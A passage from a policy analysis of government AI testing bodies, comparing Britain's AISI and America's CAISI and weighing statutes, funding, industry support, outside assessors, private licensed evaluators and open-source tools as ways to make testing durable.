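Microsoft and NIST plan to develop test methods, datasets and procedures together. A developer knows its own systems and can point out where a test would miss something, but it could also steer the shared methods towards faults it already knows how to fix. That risk supports Khlaaf's view, in *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, that evaluation should be insulated from industry. However, AISI's unfavourable report on GPT-6 Astra suggests that partnerships need not silence testers if the government lets them publish.

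### Britain and America as opposite tests

Britain offers the best evidence that relabelling can protect testing. AISI put "security" in its name, kept its research on loss of control going while ministers mostly talked about growth, and had that research ready when the incidents of 2026 made it urgent. The American centre put "standards" and "innovation" in its name, but its remit was mostly about security. It kept testing for a year and gained agreements with more developers, then lost the lead on cyber testing and much of its freedom to publish.

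CISA has "security" in its name and was cut anyway, which suggests that the word alone would not have protected CAISI. CAISI and its British counterpart, AISI, also differed in more than name. CAISI's annual allocation is about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. Britain had promised to maintain AISI's funding before renaming it, and no British agency is known to have tried to take over its work. Smaller institutes in Canada, Japan and Singapore survived with "safety" in their names, so a new label was not always necessary.

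The testing bodies' later work matched their written instructions more closely than their names. Kyle's letter kept risks from the models themselves within AISI's remit and excluded bias, and AISI's output mostly followed that division. Lutnick's statement listed cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and he asked for comparisons with foreign AI. CAISI's later publications closely matched that list and request. People who accept a new name to save a testing programme therefore have more to gain by arguing over its instructions than over the name, including whether testers may publish their findings.

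## What makes a testing programme durable?

A statute would make CAISI harder to close, but it would not guarantee the centre money, staff or the freedom to publish. People who want government testing to last have also proposed bigger budgets, support from AI companies and outside assessors. Each of these would help against a particular danger, but probably none alone would have prevented what happened in June 2026, when an executive order left CAISI out and officials told it to stop publishing.

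### A bill to put CAISI into law

Congress has never formally authorised CAISI, as FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* reports. The Commerce Department set it up and could close it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican congressman from California, wants Congress to make it permanent. He told a hearing that it is unhealthy for every new administration to "spin up a brand-new agency", according to MeriTalk's *Obernolte Plans to Introduce Bill to Permanently Establish CAISI*. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that CAISI should have a basis in law but wanted it to concentrate on writing standards.

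In September 2024, when CAISI was still the US AI Safety Institute, the House Science Committee approved H.R. 9497, a bill similar to Obernolte's H.R. 9363 of June 2026. The earlier bill never became law. Its stated purpose was to keep the United States ahead in evaluating the "robustness, resilience, and safety" of AI systems. H.R. 9363 states almost the same purpose, but without those words.

The draft text of 16 June, U.S. Congress' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), would give CAISI a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, which has the same initials as its second. The centre would stay inside NIST. The other main provisions are these:

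- The director would make voluntary agreements with developers and run classified and unclassified evaluations of risks to national and economic security. The centre would assess models from the United States and from its adversaries.
- The White House would have to include the director whenever it brings agencies together on AI policy. The director could also send findings straight to the National Security Council.
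- Within 180 days the centre would publish a definition of the "covered frontier systems" it tests.
- The director could publish evaluations but would not have to.
- Information from a developer would stay secret unless the developer agreed to its release, and no government, federal or local, could use it to regulate that developer.
- The centre would have no power to regulate or enforce anything, and its legal basis would expire after five years.

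The provision on White House meetings addresses a weakness, because CAISI's tests had little influence on the decisions about Mythos and GPT-5.6. A published definition would also improve on the June order's classified threshold, and could cover biological dangers as well as hacking.

The bill would do much less for openness, because it does not require CAISI to publish its evaluations. Officials could still tell the director to publish nothing, as they did in 2026. The consent rule might even make CAISI's reports more one-sided. Testers need no information from a Chinese developer whose model anyone can download, so they could publish their findings without its consent. For an unreleased American model, they would have to keep the developer's information secret. It is unclear whether that would include what testers learned by using the model themselves.

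The draft bill would not make the director's job secure either. The commerce secretary would appoint the director, and the bill sets no fixed term and no limit on dismissal. In 2026 the centre lost two directors in about three months, and the bill would not have prevented that.

Only Congress can abolish an agency established by statute, but an administration can still leave it too weak to do much. Congress established CISA, the cybersecurity agency, by law in 2018, and the Trump administration cut its staff by a third. If passed soon, H.R. 9363 would at least keep CAISI in existence through the next change of president, in January 2029.

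### Unanimous in committee, then stuck

The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. According to its records, the committee first adopted a replacement text with technical changes and then added several tasks. These include following trends in AI that carries out AI research by itself, a subject missing from CAISI's published reports since 2024, and developing standards for AI agents. Valerie Foushee, a Democrat who co-sponsored the bill, withdrew a proposal for child safety assessments.

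H.R. 9363 then stalled. It was one of 11 bills that Obernolte and his Democratic partner, Lori Trahan, had taken from a 269-page draft, because the full package would have had to pass through as many as eight committees. None of the 11 had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Obernolte hoped to recombine them for a vote in December. No vote on H.R. 9363 had been reported by the start of that month.

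Little time remains to pass the bill, because unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Democrats will then control both chambers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). A new version has a fair chance of passing, since the committee's Democrats voted for this one. George Whitesides, the Democrat who proposed tracking automated AI research, now co-chairs a cross-party group on AI safety in the House. But Trahan is already rewriting another part of the package, which covers rules for frontier developers, and may go ahead without Obernolte. If the new majority ties CAISI's legal status to stricter rules, it could lose the Republican support that made the vote unanimous.

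### Britain has managed without a statute

AISI has no statutory basis either, though in 2024 its leaders called the plan to give it one a critical step. Rost notes that a proposed Frontier AI Bill would make evaluations compulsory in Britain, but it had not passed by early 2026. Rost warns that nothing would replace AISI if it failed or lost political support.

So far AISI has done better without a law than CISA has with one. AISI outlasted the Conservative government that founded it, a change of prime minister within Labour and the break-up of its parent department, and its budget grew. But ministers wanted it each time, so its record doesn't show whether it would survive a government that didn't. A statute would matter most in that case, because ministers would have to explain to Parliament why they wanted to close the institute and ask it to agree.

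### Ten million dollars a year

CAISI received $10 million in each fiscal year from 2024 to 2026, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Its funding survived the change from Biden to Trump, but did not grow when the number of developers with agreements rose from two to five.

The Associated Press puts CAISI's allocation at about one-eighth of AISI's budget, which would make AISI's budget roughly $80 million a year. That fits the £60 million a year in Britain's 2025 Spending Review. The table compares these sums with the proposals for CAISI.

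| Body and source of the figure | Money per year |
|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2024 to 2026 | $10 million |
| CAISI, under H.R. 9363 | $20 million |
| CAISI, in the White House's request for fiscal 2027 | $28 million |
| CAISI, what Obernolte thinks it needs | About $100 million |
| AISI, before the October 2026 Budget | About $80 million |
| AISI, with the new money spread over three years | About $130 million |

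Obernolte thus thinks his own bill offers a fifth of what CAISI needs. The original draft package, released two weeks before the bill, had offered the full $100 million a year for three years. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that in committee he called the lower figure "insufficient" and proposed restoring the higher one, then withdrew the amendment because nobody could yet say what the right amount was. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also favoured more money but did not want the sum to endanger the bill.

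Even the $20 million would only be an authorisation, which permits Congress to spend up to that amount but leaves the money itself to a separate spending law each year. The White House has asked for more than the bill would authorise. In a budget presentation, NIST (2026) planned to raise CAISI's funding from $11 million to $28 million in fiscal 2027 (FedScoop gives a slightly lower starting figure). The stated aims are faster innovation, wider use of American AI abroad and "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". The proposed increase is therefore meant mainly to promote AI opportunity.

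CAISI may have to wait for any funding increase. Joe Courtney, a Democratic congressman, said on 5 December that he expected temporary funding to continue into March, according to Defense Daily's *Courtney Sees CR Extending Into March With Defense Increase Over FY ‘26*. Temporary funding usually holds agencies near the previous year's level. Courtney expected exceptions for urgent programmes, but he was talking about defence.

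### What does one evaluation cost?

CAISI's funding over three years totals $30 million, and NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May 2026, for an average of about $750,000 per evaluation. The real average is probably lower, because the money also paid for research, guidance and standards work, and almost five months of the 2026 fiscal year remained. Excluding the funding for those months alone lowers the average to about $650,000.

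The $750,000 average is only a rough ceiling, because CAISI also received a temporary loan and help from specialists at other agencies, both outside its annual allocation. Costs also vary widely, since a few days of automated tests cost much less than several weeks of attacks by experts.

The sum is tiny compared with what the companies spend on AI, so cost is a poor reason for a government to stop testing. It also suggests that CAISI had to spread its staff thinly. AISI has warned that cheap tests can understate a model's cyber abilities, so an office that has to test everything cheaply may miss the findings that would justify a larger budget.

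More money alone would not solve the staffing problem. The draft bill lets the commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal federal rules on pay and recruitment, whereas AISI already has more than 100 technical staff. CAISI could hire others on ordinary terms, but companies can easily beat those. Obernolte proposed removing the cap, then withdrew that amendment too. Kratsios told the House in July that good people might come for limited "tours of duty", but that this would take resources. That same week, OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, which Obernolte cited as proof that CAISI's work was urgent.

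### Why would companies want a government tester?

AI companies have supported the American centre under both presidents. According to the House Science Committee's *H.R. 9497, AI Advancement and Reliability Act* (2024), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Cohere and Scale AI endorsed the bill in 2024, as did the Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for stricter safety rules. By August 2026 OpenAI was again asking policymakers to give CAISI more money and support.

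The bills suggest what the companies stand to gain. CAISI is one office with no power to punish them, and H.R. 9363 would stop every level of government from regulating the companies using information they gave CAISI. A federal testing body also strengthens the case against separate state laws. The draft package that gave CAISI a legal basis would have overridden state rules on how developers build AI models. The override would have lasted three years unless Congress renewed it. Companies also get expert advice, which few private firms could provide, on weapons and hostile states.

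These motives are reasonable, and the support is useful to CAISI because a member of Congress who hears from OpenAI, Google and safety campaigners that an office deserves money has little reason to oppose it. At the conference Saxena covered, Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said that both large developers and safety advocates already support disclosure and outside audits.

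The weakness of industry support is that companies back testing on terms they can accept. Anthropic, for example, has circulated a draft bill under which the government would act only if an evaluation found an imminent catastrophic risk, such as a cyberattack that could kill at least 50 people or do $1 billion of damage. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, which describes the draft, warns that such thresholds put developers' priorities ahead of more common harms. A company can lobby for a larger testing body and still decide which models that body can test, for how long and with how much information.

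AISI and CAISI both have a reason to be careful about what they publish, because they will need the same companies' help with the next model. AISI's unfavourable report on GPT-6 Astra shows that it can still criticise a partner. But outsiders would find it hard to notice if testers softened a finding or a company gave them less access after a bad report. Rost points out that developers can withdraw their cooperation at any time and that AISI could do nothing about it. The EU's legal power to demand access would avoid that particular problem if the AI Office used it.

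### Outside assessors for the secret tests

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed a check on the cyber tests that the NSA now leads. Its author, Mingyan (Iris) Liu, wants the Pentagon to appoint federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors. These are research organisations that work for government sponsors under long-term contracts. Liu names four candidates:

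- MITRE's National Security Engineering Center
- the Institute for Defense Analyses' Center for Communications and Computing
- MIT Lincoln Laboratory
- Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute

Their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on AI developers for money and have no stake in how the government classifies a model. They also have secure buildings, technical staff and experience with the agencies that run the tests. Government officials would still make the final decision, as they do when they approve cloud computing services for federal use after an outside assessment.

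Liu accepts that another step would take time and money but thinks this is manageable because the centres already have contracts with the Pentagon. Time may be the harder problem, because the order gives the government at most 30 days before a model goes to trusted partners, and an outside assessor would need part of that period.

The proposal would make the assessors independent of AI companies, but much less independent of the government. The Pentagon, which would appoint them, is also one of the three departments that build the classified benchmark. Such a centre could catch technical mistakes, which are Liu's main concern, but it would be in a weak position to object if the White House ignored a result. The public would probably never hear of the disagreement.

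### Auditors chosen by the companies they audit

The plans for private evaluators have the opposite weakness, since these evaluators would be independent of the government but rely on the companies. *Key Institutional Considerations* examines "independent verification organizations", licensed expert bodies that would check whether an AI system meets set requirements. Its authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or promote evaluation, so they have an interest in the market growing, but they criticise how it is forming.

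Developers mostly choose their outside evaluators, set the terms and often pay them. According to the paper, some developers have withheld details about their models or allowed very little time for tests. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to embed evaluators in their companies. These evaluators may see much more, but each company still decides whom to invite. The Associated Press reports that the companies can also limit these evaluators' access or stop using them.

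The paper compares AI evaluators with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid agencies to rate the securities they sold, and a bank that disliked one agency's rating could try another. This gave the agencies a reason to be generous, and investors relied on top ratings for securities backed by risky mortgages. An AI evaluator that wants repeat business has a similar reason to be lenient.

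The authors propose separating payment from choice:

1. A law would make developers pay fees into a common fund, on a sliding scale.
2. An administrator independent of the companies would choose and pay the evaluator.
3. The evaluator would record its plan and the access it needs before starting. A neutral authority would settle disputes over access.
4. The company and the body that licenses evaluators would receive the full report. The public would get a statement of what the evaluator tested, the overall result and its limits.

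One of the proposed rules would also be useful to government testers. If a company withheld evidence, the evaluator would report that it could not reach a conclusion, so the company could not get a clean result by hiding evidence. AISI and CAISI could adopt this rule without a new law, although a company might respond by ending its voluntary agreement.

Neither the proposed fund nor most of the institutions around it exist. The proposal acknowledges that the field lacks agreed ways to certify evaluators and prove that their methods work. The few qualified people often share friends, former employers and opinions with developers' staff. The White House faced a version of this problem when it removed Collin Burns from CAISI, reportedly because of his ties to Anthropic.

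The paper bases its fees partly on those that American drug companies have paid since 1992 towards the government's review of their medicines. A public agency decides whether each drug is safe. Developers could pay for CAISI's tests in the same way, which would make CAISI less dependent on yearly spending laws. CAISI would then rely on the industry for money as well as access, so Congress would have to set the fees and make them compulsory.

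### Would private testing push out government testing?

Lawmakers are already building a role for private evaluators. The paper lists these measures among others:

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| Connecticut HB 5222 | Passed in May 2026 | Sets up a pilot with up to five approved evaluators; companies that pass may use the result in civil cases |
| Illinois SB 315 | Law since July 2026 | Requires yearly independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028 |
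| California SB 813 | Passed in September 2026 | Lets evaluators apply for state approval, but does not make developers use them |
| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in Congress in July 2026 | Would require assessments every six months by evaluators licensed through the Commerce Department |

Private and government testing could complement each other if they covered different subjects. Under one proposal, independent evaluators would examine how organisations use AI, because the same model may need a check when it screens job applicants but not when it drafts emails. Government testers have done little such evaluation and could concentrate on tests that need secret knowledge of weapons and foreign attackers.

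Most of the new measures concentrate on catastrophic risks from frontier models, which CAISI and AISI already test for. A government looking for savings could therefore argue that it no longer needs its own testers, because companies are paying others to do the same work. The White House accord, under which companies pay for assessments of their own models, makes that argument easier.

The American proposals also conflict with each other. The draft package of June 2026 would have made CAISI responsible for licensing private evaluators, while H.R. 9363 would confirm its role as a tester. *Key Institutional Considerations* argues that a licensing body should never carry out evaluations itself, because it would have a conflict of interest. If Congress accepted that principle and still chose CAISI to issue licences, CAISI would have to stop testing. It would survive, with a statute and perhaps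 a larger budget, but without the work the government founded it to do. Concentrating on standards, as Kratsios wants, would also move it away from testing.

It would be safer for a different body to issue the licences and for CAISI to remain a tester. Government testers could then repeat some private evaluations and compare the results. Without that check, Congress would find it hard to tell a careful auditor from a lenient one. There is no clear sign yet that private auditors have replaced government testing anywhere, but most of the arrangements are only a few months old.

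### Tools that anyone can keep

Some of a testing body's work can outlast the body itself. AISI has made Inspect, its software for running evaluations, open source. Rost counts this as a partial safeguard, because the tools would remain available if a minister closed the institute or changed its remit. A university, a company or another government could then continue developing them. Published methods, including the international network's guide and NIST's guidance, offer a similar safeguard.

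Releasing testing tools such as Inspect as open-source software is an inexpensive way to protect a programme's work, and no later government can easily withdraw them. But software cannot replace access to an unreleased model, and test questions become less useful once developers have trained models on them. Someone also has to keep the tools up to date as models improve. If AISI closed, outsiders could use Inspect to test models already on the market, but they usually could not examine a dangerous model until it was public.
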